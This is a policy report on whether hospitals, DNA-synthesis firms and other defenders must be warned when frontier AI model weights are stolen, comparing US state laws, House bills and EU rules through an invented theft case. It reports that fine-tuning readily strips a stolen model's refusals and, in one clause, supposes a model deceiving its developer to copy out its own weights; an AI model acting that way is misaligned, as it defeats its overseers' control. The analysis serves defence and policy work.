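# Whether downstream defenders must be told when dangerous AI model weights have been stolen

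## What is lost when model weights are stolen, and who could act on the news

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces. A large language model has billions of them, and together with the layout of the network they determine how the model responds to any input. Leading developers keep the weights of their best models secret and sell access to the models over the internet. Some of these models have hazardous capabilities, meaning they could materially help someone cause mass harm, mainly through cyberattacks or biological weapons.

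Weight theft, or exfiltration, is the unauthorized copying of weights out of the developer's control. The people best placed to limit the harm mostly work outside the developer, at software firms, cloud companies, hospitals, laboratories that make DNA to order, and rival AI developers. If the developer or a government keeps the theft secret, these downstream defenders carry on as before. Some people want defenders told promptly. Others want the developer to tell only the government, in confidence. A middle position is to warn a limited group of defenders who agree not to pass the news on. The choice depends a good deal on what the thief has gained and what the developer can still do about it.

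### Why a copy is enough

Training a leading AI model costs far more than running it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a study of how developers could protect weights, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Processing a thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) cost less than half a cent. At that price, GPT-4's training cost would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. The figures have changed with newer models, but a thief still avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model.

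Besides the weights, the thief needs computing power and the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into. RAND considered the architecture harder to protect than the weights, because it is a small amount of information that many employees must know, and thought a thief might be able to infer it from the weights anyway. Sella Nevo, the study's first author, said in an interview that the thief also needs some knowledge of machine learning, but he thought all these requirements were minor compared with producing the weights (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*). Hardware is perhaps the hardest of them to get. The largest models already took up terabytes in 2024, and a model that size needs many specialised chips, which a state can supply itself but a criminal group would probably have to rent.

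A thief who steals model weights gains more than one who steals only know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights, a discrete digital object, with techniques scattered across code, documents and researchers' heads. According to The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, the 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal messaging system exposed design details, a loss of know-how. A thief with such details still has to gather data and pay for a training run, whereas a thief with the weights has the finished model and can learn some of the techniques by studying it.

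### What the developer can no longer do

When people use a model through the developer's own service, the developer can watch for suspicious patterns, block dangerous answers, close accounts, correct a flaw for all users at once or withdraw the model. It has none of these controls over a stolen copy running on someone else's computers.

Stolen weights still carry the refusals that the developer trained into the model, but these are easy to remove. Nevo pointed out that fine-tuning, a short further round of training on chosen examples, is enough. In November 2026 an intruder at Prime Intellect, a company that hosts models for others, swapped an openly available DeepSeek model for a public copy that someone had altered to stop it refusing. Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* reports that in the company's own tests, refusals on one standard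 set of harmful requests fell from 98 in 100 to 1 in 100, while scores on two capability tests did not fall.

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is a sturdier defence than adding safeguards after training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which filtering resisted hostile fine-tuning ten times better. But filtering is little help once tests show that a model has a hazardous capability, because it has already failed to keep that capability out.

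Rodriguez asked Nevo, in effect, whether a developer could simply wait for a stolen model to go out of date. Nevo answered that it depends on the worry. In a race between countries, a stolen model loses value as better ones appear, although it may still save the thief years. If the worry is that someone will use the model "to do something terrible", it hardly matters that its developer has a stronger one a few months later. The thief's advantage does eventually shrink when anyone can download equally able models. Bengio and colleagues put leading closed models less than a year ahead of open ones. By October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* had reported a shorter gap for cybersecurity. So the period in which a theft gives an attacker something otherwise out of reach may last only months, and a warning that comes late in that period is much less useful.

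### What does not count as weight theft

Newspapers and officials use "theft" and "stealing" for several events that leave the developer much better off than the theft of model weights would. One is unauthorized access to a hosted model, which runs on the developer's or a cloud company's computers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes a growing trade called LLMjacking, in which criminals hijack a company's access to language models and resell it. Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges reach $1 million at some victims before anyone revoked the access. Those losses were serious, but revoking the access ended them. According to techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation*, the outsiders who reached Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April 2026, partly by guessing its online location, also gained use of the model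 but not a full copy of it.

Distillation is harder to classify. The distiller asks a model a great many questions and trains a rival model on the answers. In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cyber agency CISA warned that six China-based firms had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios have both called the practice "stealing". Its effects may well be grave, since the imitator can give its own model away. But the imitator gets only an approximation of the original and has to pay to train it. The questions also go through the developer's service, where staff have some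 chance of noticing them and cutting them off. The Cipher Brief's contributor expects a state that steals a model to distil it into smaller, cheaper ones. Defenders who searched only for the original file would miss these smaller models.

Deliberate open release comes closest to theft in its technical consequences. A developer that publishes weights cannot call them back or make anyone install a correction. But it chooses when to publish, and Bengio and colleagues explain that it can first filter the training data, let outside auditors examine the model, or release it to progressively larger groups. A stolen model may come with none of these precautions, and the thief faces none of the legal or commercial pressure that restrains a company. A bank or a public health agency can also prepare for an open release because it is public, whereas only the thief may know about a theft.

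### The record so far

The nearest early case involved LLaMA, a language model whose weights Meta offered in February 2023 to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted the weights online for anyone to download. Meta was already distributing copies, so this was somewhere between a release and a theft, but RAND's study cites it in connection with leading models that had "irreversibly leaked".

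As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft. Nothing made public by early December 2026 appears to change this for the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. The closest case is a pair of breaches in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, which runs and adapts models for more than 10,000 customers. Fireworks confirmed that intruders had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the company's bulletin, specifies unfinished model weights. Access to the weights does not establish that they were copied, and half-trained customer models are very different from a frontier system with hazardous capabilities.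 The case still shows that accurate notice can come late. Fireworks' first notice, on 9 October, reported no sign that model data had been exposed, and the company corrected its account a month later, after a second intrusion. Greig reports that Notion, a software company that used Fireworks, heard on 6 November that intruders might have reached its customers' data.

The almost empty record of weight thefts should give little comfort. KQED, the San Francisco broadcaster, made a similar point about failures to contain AI systems, which only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed. It noted that no rule in force compelled public disclosure, so silence from the other developers did not show that nothing had happened to them. Victims may also not know that they have been breached. Nevo estimates that the intruders in the SolarWinds espionage campaign, which began in 2019 and ran through a software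 supplier's updates, spent about 14 months inside their targets' networks before anyone caught them. He adds that governments often classify their findings about such losses and that companies tend to play them down.

There are also reasons to expect attempts to succeed. Bengio and colleagues report research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. Nevo illustrates the risk from insiders by supposing that 50 employees can read the weights and the developer is 98% sure of each one's honesty. If the employees' temptations are independent, the chance that all 50 stay honest is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%, which leaves nearly a two-in-three chance of a leak. The 98% is assumed, not measured, and employees' susceptibility to bribery is not independent, but the example shows how quickly small doubts add up. The record supports little more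 than the claim that no theft of a frontier model has been publicly proved.

### Who could act on the news

RAND's study of how to prevent theft deliberately leaves out planning for the aftermath. The first question after a theft is how far the news travels. In the simplest picture, it passes from the developer to the government, then to chosen defenders, and finally to the public. Government-only notice is a confidential report that stops with a public authority. Limited-circle notice is a warning to selected defenders, under agreed limits on passing it on. Public notice is an announcement that anyone can read, including the thief.

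A spy agency may learn of a theft before the developer does because, as Bengio and colleagues observe, governments have access to classified intelligence that AI companies lack. A developer that knows of a theft can also warn defenders directly, unless a law or promise prevents it. Telling more people allows more of them to act but increases the risk of a leak. Officials who wait can still tell more people later, but those people will have less time to respond.

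The downstream defenders fall into five groups:

- Biosecurity bodies, among them DNA-synthesis firms, public health laboratories and the holders of medical stockpiles, could look harder for dangerous orders and unusual outbreaks.
- Cyber defenders, meaning the security teams of software makers, hospitals, utilities and other network operators, could close known holes sooner.
- Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, could check whether someone is running the stolen model on their machines.
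- Other AI developers could search their own systems for the same intruder.
- The public, including the many small organisations that no confidential list would cover, could take simple precautions and press for answers.

Bengio and colleagues list several of these measures as examples of "resilience", but caution that there is little concrete evidence of how well such measures work against AI-related harm. The channels for reaching defenders are also weak. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research what the field most needed. Better sharing of information and incident reports ranked second in importance, behind only a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage. Some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for a company that sells security services to AI developers, but the company would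 not obviously profit from more incident sharing.

### An invented case

This report uses an invented theft throughout to test the arguments, because no real one is available. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a paper on how the US government would cope with AI-related threats, also includes a theft scenario, in which a foreign state steals the weights of a powerful American model.

A developer has trained but not yet released a model. In tests, the model finds and exploits unknown flaws in widely used software, and it gives real help with pathogen work. On day 0, a security engineer notices that a maintenance account has been sending encrypted data out of the company every night for three weeks. The transfers total about two terabytes, close to the size of the weights. RAND expected the size of frontier models to make copying easier to spot, but two terabytes sent over 21 nights, eight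 hours a night, averages about 26 megabits per second, roughly what one household uses to stream a film in high resolution.

The intruder's tools resemble those of a foreign state's intelligence service. Because the data were encrypted, the developer cannot prove that they were the weights or that the copy is complete. The developer tells the government on day 1. On day 3, investigators ask the developer to tell no one else for 60 days, because they are watching the servers that received the data and expect the intruder to abandon those servers at the first sign of discovery.

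The harm from silence depends on lead time, the time between a defender learning of the theft and the first harmful use of the stolen model. If that first use comes on day 90, a hospital network told on day 3 has 87 days to prepare, while one told when the silence ends on day 63 has 27. If it comes on day 40, the second network learns of the theft after the attack. The state might also keep the model for quiet espionage and never use it in a way these defenders would notice, in which case the investigators lose nothing by waiting. On day 3, neither the investigators nor the developer can tell which of these will happen.

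## Who must be told under present laws and pending bills

In the hypothetical case, the developer tells the government about the suspected theft on day 1. California's SB 53 would not require this report, because nobody has yet been hurt. SB 53 is the only one of three state laws on frontier AI incidents whose reporting rules already apply. Two bills in Congress would require a report, and European rules require one, at least from developers that have signed a voluntary code.

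Present laws and pending bills differ on whether a theft must be reported before it causes physical harm, who receives the report, how soon it is due, and whether the recipient may pass it on. The last difference matters most to a hospital or a DNA-synthesis firm, which gets no advance warning if the report stops at a government office.

### State laws that wait for an injury

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of frontier models (those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations) to report "critical safety incidents". Under SB 53, copying the weights, or exfiltration, qualifies only if it "results in death or bodily injury" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). SB 315, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), has the same wording. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not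 Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) found the definition identical in all three states.

A theft could also become reportable under a separate heading for catastrophic harm, if a single resulting incident killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or caused more than $1 billion in property damage. The developer would apparently owe no report if a thief used the stolen model for a cyberattack that cost $900 million and injured nobody. Only one heading requires no harm, and it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model that used deception to copy out its own weights might meet that test, but a human theft of the same file would not.

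California developers must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Members of the public can also report incidents there (California Governor's Office, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. It gives developers 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. Their reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois also allows 72 hours, and its developers must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. The Illinois law was signed on 6 July, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). The reporting rules in New York and Illinois start on 1 January 2027.

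The reports are brief. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York's form must capture the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short and plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. California's form requires the same information. A developer could complete either form without mentioning who the thief was, how the thief got in or what the model can do, the facts a defender would most want.

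California and Illinois have a faster rule for emergencies. A developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours of finding that a critical safety incident could very soon kill or seriously injure someone. But a theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only once it has killed or injured someone, so the 24-hour rule can speed up only warnings of further casualties, even if the thief planned an attack from the start.

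Arnold and Llerena argue that a threshold this high defeats the purpose of reporting. They were writing about an intrusion by OpenAI's models into the platform Hugging Face in July 2026, which the state laws arguably did not cover, but their reasoning also applies to theft. If developers report only mass casualties or enormous losses, officials learn little that they haven't already learned from the news. Reports are supposed to provide the information needed to judge a danger, but these laws require a report only after someone has much of that information. Arnold and Llerena would make model theft reportable "even in the absence of harm".

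The objection is stronger for weight theft than for most incidents. Since the developer cannot see how a stolen copy is used, somebody else has to trace an injury back to the model before the theft counts. A hospital under attack can see the malicious code but has little evidence of which model helped write it. Its investigators would have more reason to look for a connection if they knew about the theft, but nobody has told them. In the invented case, the California deadline might never start, even after an attack on day 40.

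A harm threshold has some merit because "unauthorized access" to weights is a broad phrase that might otherwise cover an employee who opened the wrong folder. But legislators could exclude trivial cases without waiting for an injury. Arnold and Llerena also observe that a wider trigger would add little burden because the states require so little in a report. They would keep the narrow categories for more demanding disclosures.

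### Bills that count the theft itself

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) drops the injury condition and would treat any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, and any modification or exfiltration of them, as a critical safety incident. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors, including Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a broader draft that Obernolte and Trahan had released earlier in the summer, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). That draft also left out the injury condition but gave developers the same 15 days to report as California does, according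 to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). The sponsors cut this to 72 hours after a developer has facts supporting a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

The report would go in confidence to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The FRONTIER Act would also require developers to tell law enforcement within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Theft alone qualifies as an incident, so this rule could prevent a first casualty. A developer that missed either deadline could face a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of delay.

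Onward sharing is narrower. The Under Secretary would have to limit access to staff with "a specific need to know the information". State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports. Congress and the President would get an annual report of anonymized and aggregated information, the first by 1 January 2028. It would leave out anything that might compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Most members of Congress might therefore learn of a theft in early 2027 many months later, and only as part of an aggregate figure.

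The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a June bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas, sets a longer deadline but covers more incidents. Developers would have seven days to report to the Secretary of Commerce, or less if the risk of serious harm were imminent or ongoing. They would have to report thefts, as well as failed attempts that they judged had "a credible prospect" of success. This test seems better than waiting for an injury, because a developer can apply it on the day it finds the intruder.

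Moran's bill would also require the developer to report more useful facts, namely what it knows about the suspected attacker, the route of the attack and the weakness that let it succeed. The developer would file supplementary reports as it learned more. Because of a separate duty to report dangerous cyber and weapons capabilities, Commerce might already know what a model can do before anyone steals it. The Secretary would choose which models to cover based on their capabilities or other measures of risk, so the AI Incident Reporting Act could cover a small but dangerous model that a law based only on computing power would miss.

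Within 48 hours of receiving a report of imminent or ongoing risk, the Secretary would also have to inform ten members of Congress: the Speaker, the party leaders and the chairs of six committees, including both intelligence committees. The Secretary could share reports with other agencies, including the intelligence services and law enforcement. To encourage candour, the bill would bar most uses of a report as evidence against the developer that filed it.

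A third proposal is a confidential draft bill that the developer Anthropic had been circulating in Congress before Politico published it in October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that it would require independent evaluators, who check developers' models, to tell Commerce about an imminent risk within 72 hours. That is a weak substitute for a duty on the developer, whose own security staff would usually discover a theft first. The draft would also override some state laws, including those on incident reporting. Unless the final version gives developers their own reporting duty, it could remove the state duties without replacing them. Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and has promised to rewrite it.

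None of these proposals was close to becoming law in the autumn. On 17 September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

### The European rules

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable ones. Their developers must report serious incidents without undue delay to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act defines a serious incident mainly by harm to people, property, the environment or critical infrastructure, so the definition alone leaves some doubt about whether developers must report a theft that has not yet caused such harm.

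The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, largely removes the doubt for signatories. It treats the exfiltration of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach and gives the developer five days to send a first report. Other kinds of incident have different deadlines. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares frontier AI rules in several jurisdictions, found both tiered deadlines and fixed ones, such as New York's 72 hours.

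A California developer that has signed the Code could have to report a theft to the EU within five days of learning about it, but have no duty to tell the state. The EU duty is less clear for the invented model, because the Act applies to models placed on the European market and the developer has not yet released this one.

European officials must keep such reports confidential, but Article 78(5), which Arnold and Llerena cite, lets them share the reports with foreign governments that have agreed to protect the information. US agencies might therefore learn from European officials of a theft at an American company.

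| Law or bill | Status | Does theft count without physical harm? | First recipient | Deadline | Who else may receive the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | No | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies |
| New York RAISE Act | Reporting starts 1 January 2027 | No | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Access wider than in California, according to its Senate sponsor |
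| Illinois SB 315 | Reporting starts 1 January 2027 | No | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours | Same as California |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Yes | Commerce Department | 72 hours; 24 hours to law enforcement if death or serious injury is imminent | State attorneys general who opt in; Congress and the President get totals only |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill | Yes, and credible attempts | Commerce Department | 7 days, less if harm is imminent or ongoing | Ten congressional leaders, other federal agencies |
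| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force; signing the Code is voluntary | Yes, under the Code | AI Office | 5 days under the Code | National authorities; foreign governments under confidentiality agreements |

### Whether anyone must pass the warning on

Every report in the table goes to a public authority. The California and Illinois laws and the two House bills do not require the developer or the authority to warn a hospital, a cloud provider or a rival developer. New York may be somewhat more open. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, a statement from the bill's sponsor, says that the RAISE Act "expands access to critical safety incident reports" compared with California's law. Wider access to reports would still not amount to warning the people at risk, and a theft that has injured nobody would not produce a report.

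Some defenders are part of government, though, and could be told under these laws. California and Illinois let officials forward a report to "appropriate state agencies", which could include a public health department or a state laboratory. Moran's bill would let Commerce inform federal health and cyber agencies. No similar provision covers private defenders, which include most of the companies that make DNA to order, run data centres or maintain widely used software.

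Officials may still be able to warn downstream defenders. California and Illinois exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, so outsiders cannot demand copies, but the exemption does not in itself forbid the agency to issue a warning. Before forwarding a report, officials must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The statutes leave officials to judge whether public safety is a reason to tell more people or fewer.

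The AI Incident Reporting Act offers the clearest opening for warning downstream defenders. It restricts how agencies may use a report, but not when they act to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent a risk" to national security or public safety. The Commerce Department could plausibly rely on this exception to have a cyber agency tell hospitals to fix certain flaws at once. But the bill also requires the Secretary to protect sensitive information from unauthorized disclosure, so a cautious official might think it safer to say nothing.

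The FRONTIER Act has no comparable language. Its need-to-know rule covers access to the reports, so officials might still be able to send a warning that omits the developer's name and the details of the theft. Another part of the bill allows the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict a developer's work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and requires publication of any final order. Such an order might incidentally alert defenders, but it would come only after the developer had a chance to request a hearing, officials could redact it, and it would not affect the thief's copy.

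Developers could also commit themselves to warning defenders. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, including how they respond to critical safety incidents, and to comply with it. The Illinois law will require the same from 2028, with a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. If a developer promised in its framework to warn certain defenders within three days of a suspected theft, the state could enforce that promise. Neither law requires such a promise, and a developer that made one would take on a legal risk that its competitors could avoid.

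These laws and bills also do not forbid a voluntary warning. In the invented case, the reporting rules would not make the investigators' request for 60 days of silence binding, though other laws or a contract might. Employees would have less freedom to speak up. Illinois protects staff who handle safety incidents when they report serious concerns to the state agency, the attorney general, a federal authority or someone with authority inside the company. That protection does not cover warning a hospital's security team, although the state's general whistleblower law still applies.

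Arnold and Llerena think governments should have a clearer power to inform vulnerable companies and the public "where appropriate". One reason is that a developer has already borne most of the cost once it has gathered the facts and filed a report, and the information is of little use if it stays with an agency that cannot act on it. They accept that details can help attackers or expose trade secrets. They ask for a power to warn rather than a duty, so defenders would depend on an official deciding to use it.

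The FRONTIER Act might prevent a state from going further and creating a duty to warn defenders. It would override state rules on incident reports to government bodies, including reports of stolen weights. It would also override state rules on what developers must disclose to "any State, member of the public, or other person" about a model's capabilities, where the disclosure relates to communicating or reducing catastrophic risk. A state law that ordered developers to tell hospitals what a stolen model could do would arguably fall within that wording. General laws that do not single out AI developers would survive, but a statute written for this problem might not. In that case, Congress would have declined to require a warning to defenders and, perhaps unintentionally, prevented states from requiring one.

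## The case for telling defenders promptly

Under the laws and bills described so far, news of a theft can reach a public authority and go no further. People who want defenders told promptly argue that nobody can undo the theft, so only defence remains. They also argue that the thief already knows about it, so secrecy mainly keeps the news from the people the thief might attack. Most of the people who could mount a defence work outside government, and their work takes weeks. On this view, a warning is worth most on the day the developer discovers the theft, and less each day after.

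### How well the premises hold

A developer cannot undo the theft of model weights the way a company can reset stolen passwords. It might be able to in the first days after a theft, if the thief's only copy is still on a server that investigators can seize. In the hypothetical case, though, data have been arriving at the thief's servers for three weeks, and investigators cannot rule out that the thief has made more copies.

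The thief knows about the theft but may not know that the developer has noticed. The investigators in the invented case want to keep that secret, because they would lose a source of intelligence if the thief abandoned the servers they are watching. The secret has no value to a hospital, which faces the same stolen model whether or not the thief abandons those servers.

Officials cannot install updates on a private hospital's computers or check the customers of a DNA-synthesis firm, so somebody has to tell the people who can. Arnold and Llerena write that "information is only as valuable as the actions it informs." They criticize reports that stay with a state agency that has no power to act, and the same criticism applies to a federal office when only private organizations can take the useful steps. They would limit rapid reporting to a small number of severe incidents. When a full report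 would interfere with the emergency response, they suggest sending a simple notice first and the details later, and a developer could warn defenders the same way.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) comes closest to describing a working procedure. Before releasing a frontier system, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system poses no unacceptable risk. Any event that weakened a claim in this argument would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours. The agency would coordinate containment with companies and other agencies. Later it would investigate the cause and could order all relevant developers to improve their security.

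Ortega gives the example of a developer that finds someone has used its system to prepare deceptive emails to employees of the electricity grid, presumably to bring the grid down. The developer blocks the attacker's access and calls the agency six hours after the discovery. The agency warns the grid's operators, checks that the attack has not yet happened and helps them protect their staff. It starts investigating the cause 20 days after the report, once the danger has passed.

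The example depends on the developer having records that reveal the target and being able to shut the attacker out. After a theft, the developer would have neither, so the agency would have to warn whole sectors instead of one grid. Ortega also limits the proposal to publicly released systems, which would exclude the invented model. The paper accepts, though, that developers could in principle write such cases for systems they use only internally. If a case existed, a theft would almost certainly count as an incident, because any claim that relied on the developer's safeguards would be false for the stolen copy.

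### What each defender could do

A warning helps only if it leads defenders to do something they would not have done anyway. This test is hard to meet because much of the usual security advice applies whether or not weights have been stolen. The last column below is a judgement based on what each group controls, not a measurement.

| Defender | Extra steps after a warning | Likely value |
|---|---|---|
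| Software makers | Move staff to finding flaws; release finished fixes sooner | High, if the developer shares the flaws its model found |
| Hospitals, utilities and other network operators | Install updates within days; disconnect machines that need no internet link; hunt for intruders | Moderate, but hard to keep up for months |
| DNA-synthesis firms | Check customers more closely; hold doubtful orders for an expert to review | Moderate, unless the buyer can go to a laxer firm |
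| Public health bodies | Test unusual clusters of illness sooner; check medical stocks | Small, unless the warning names a kind of pathogen |
| Cloud providers | Review large new rentals of AI chips; look for the stolen file | Very little against a state with its own chips |
| Other AI developers | Search their systems for the same intruder | High, if they get the intruder's tools and addresses |
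| The public | Install updates; back up files | Very little |

Cyber defenders can do the most with a prompt warning. When a software maker publishes a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw and then attack everyone who has not yet updated. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on 18 recent Firefox security fixes, and the model built working attacks from eight of them without human help. It also built eight complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, and each attack gave an ordinary user's account full control of the machine. If a thief had a model like this, an operator that usually waits a month to install updates would be much safer installing them within two days.

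Operators have good reason to install security fixes quickly even without a theft. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, it turned Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. If operators were told of a theft, they would also know that a capable state now has a better model. That might persuade a reluctant hospital board to accept a weekend of downtime, though warnings may not persuade such boards at all.

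A warning would give biological defenders less usable information. A synthesis firm that hears only that a stolen model "helps with pathogen work" does not know which genetic sequences to look for. It could still question its customers more closely for a few months, though this would delay legitimate research. Open models weaken the case for a special warning here too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, was only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks and refused none of the testers' hazardous tasks.

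Cloud providers could search their storage for a file identical to the stolen one, but the thief could defeat the search by encrypting the file or altering it, even with light fine-tuning. A model that the thief offers to customers is easier to recognise. Banerjee suggests in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a developer could train its model in advance to react to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on suspicious services. This test would not find a copy that a state runs on its own chips for its spies.

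Members of the public could do very little beyond what they should already be doing, so the better reason for public notice is that it reaches small organisations that private lists miss.

### How long the stolen model keeps its edge

The thief's advantage lasts until open models catch up, and estimates of that lag vary with the test. Epoch AI estimated the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October 2026. In mid-2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short cyber tasks and a set of simulated attacks, including a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts leading open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's testing centre,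 CAISI, matches GLM-5.2's cyber abilities with those of a closed model released four months earlier, and its overall abilities with those of one released six months earlier. On Epoch AI's general index, the average lag since January 2026 has been four months.

Lyptus Research estimated that open models lag 5.7 months behind closed ones in offensive cyber skills, according to The Decoder. It also found that the length of the tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long they take a person, had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. On these figures, a thief with the best closed model could complete tasks about twice as long as an attacker with the best open one could.

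The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on, and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. AISI also cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. All these estimates also compare released models. If a thief takes an unreleased model, as in the invented case, the thief's advantage lasts for the usual lag plus the time released closed models take to catch up.

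### What 60 days of silence costs

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) analyses when giving selected defenders a model before its public release is worthwhile. The head start helps only if they finish their protective work before attackers obtain an equivalent and before the model becomes public. A simple model of theft warnings can use much the same condition.

Count the days from the discovery of the theft. A defender hears of it on day *d* and needs *w* days to prepare. On day *T* a comparable model becomes openly available. If the first misuse comes before day *d + w*, the defence is not ready. If it comes between *d + w* and *T*, the defence is in place and the warning has helped. After *T* anyone could mount the same attack, so the theft no longer makes the difference. Writing *F(t)* for the probability that misuse has begun by day *t*:

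harm avoided = *H* × *s* × [*F(T)* − *F(d + w)*]

Here *H* is the harm an attack would do to an unprepared defender, and *s* is the share of that harm the finished defence would prevent. If *d + w* is later than *T*, the warning prevents no harm.

In the invented case, *d* is 3 if the developer warns defenders at once and 63 if it waits out the investigators' 60 days. A lag of six and a half months, the middle of Epoch AI's range, puts *T* at about day 195. Suppose the first misuse is equally likely on any day up to then, and a hospital network needs 30 days to update its software, isolate its oldest machines and look for intruders. If it hears on day 3, it is ready on day 33 and protected for the remaining 162 of the 195 days, or 83%. If it hears on day 63, it is protected for 102 days, or 52%.

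The table repeats the calculation for a slower defender and for other lags. The 120-day lag is the low end of AISI's range, and the 390-day lag is Epoch AI's figure adjusted upward, as would be needed if public tests understate the gap by half.

| Comparable open model arrives | 30 days' work, told on day 3 | 30 days' work, told on day 63 | 90 days' work, told on day 3 | 90 days' work, told on day 63 |
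|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 120 | 73% | 23% | 23% | 0% |
| Day 195 | 83% | 52% | 52% | 22% |
| Day 390 | 92% | 76% | 76% | 61% |

With a 195-day window, the fast and the slow defender both lose 60 days of protection to silence, but the slow one would have had far fewer days to begin with. With a 120-day window, silence would delay the slow defender's finish to day 153, too late for the warning to matter. The percentage losses look worst for the 120-day window, but the stakes are lower because everyone would face the same danger only four months later without the theft.

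The benefit of prompt notice depends heavily on *s*, the share of the damage that a defender's preparations would prevent. If the hospital network's preparations would prevent a fifth, telling it 60 days sooner would prevent about another 6% of the expected damage in the 195-day case, or roughly $62 million for an attack that would do $1 billion of harm. If the daily risk is constant until misuse begins, with an average wait of 90 days, the 60-day delay lowers the fast defender's chance of being ready for an attack within the window from 58% to 24%. These estimates assume that the thief does not just keep the model for quiet espionage.

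An official silence of 60 days is realistic. US securities rules require listed companies to disclose material cyber incidents, but the Attorney General can delay this for up to 30 days, and then for up to 30 more, if disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety (Department of Justice, 2023). In extraordinary circumstances, a final delay of up to 60 days is possible, according to National Law Review, bringing the total to 120 days. If defenders also heard nothing for 120 days, the hospital network would be ready only on day 153 and protected for 22% of the window. However, these provisions delay an announcement to investors and do not in themselves stop a company from warning a hospital privately.

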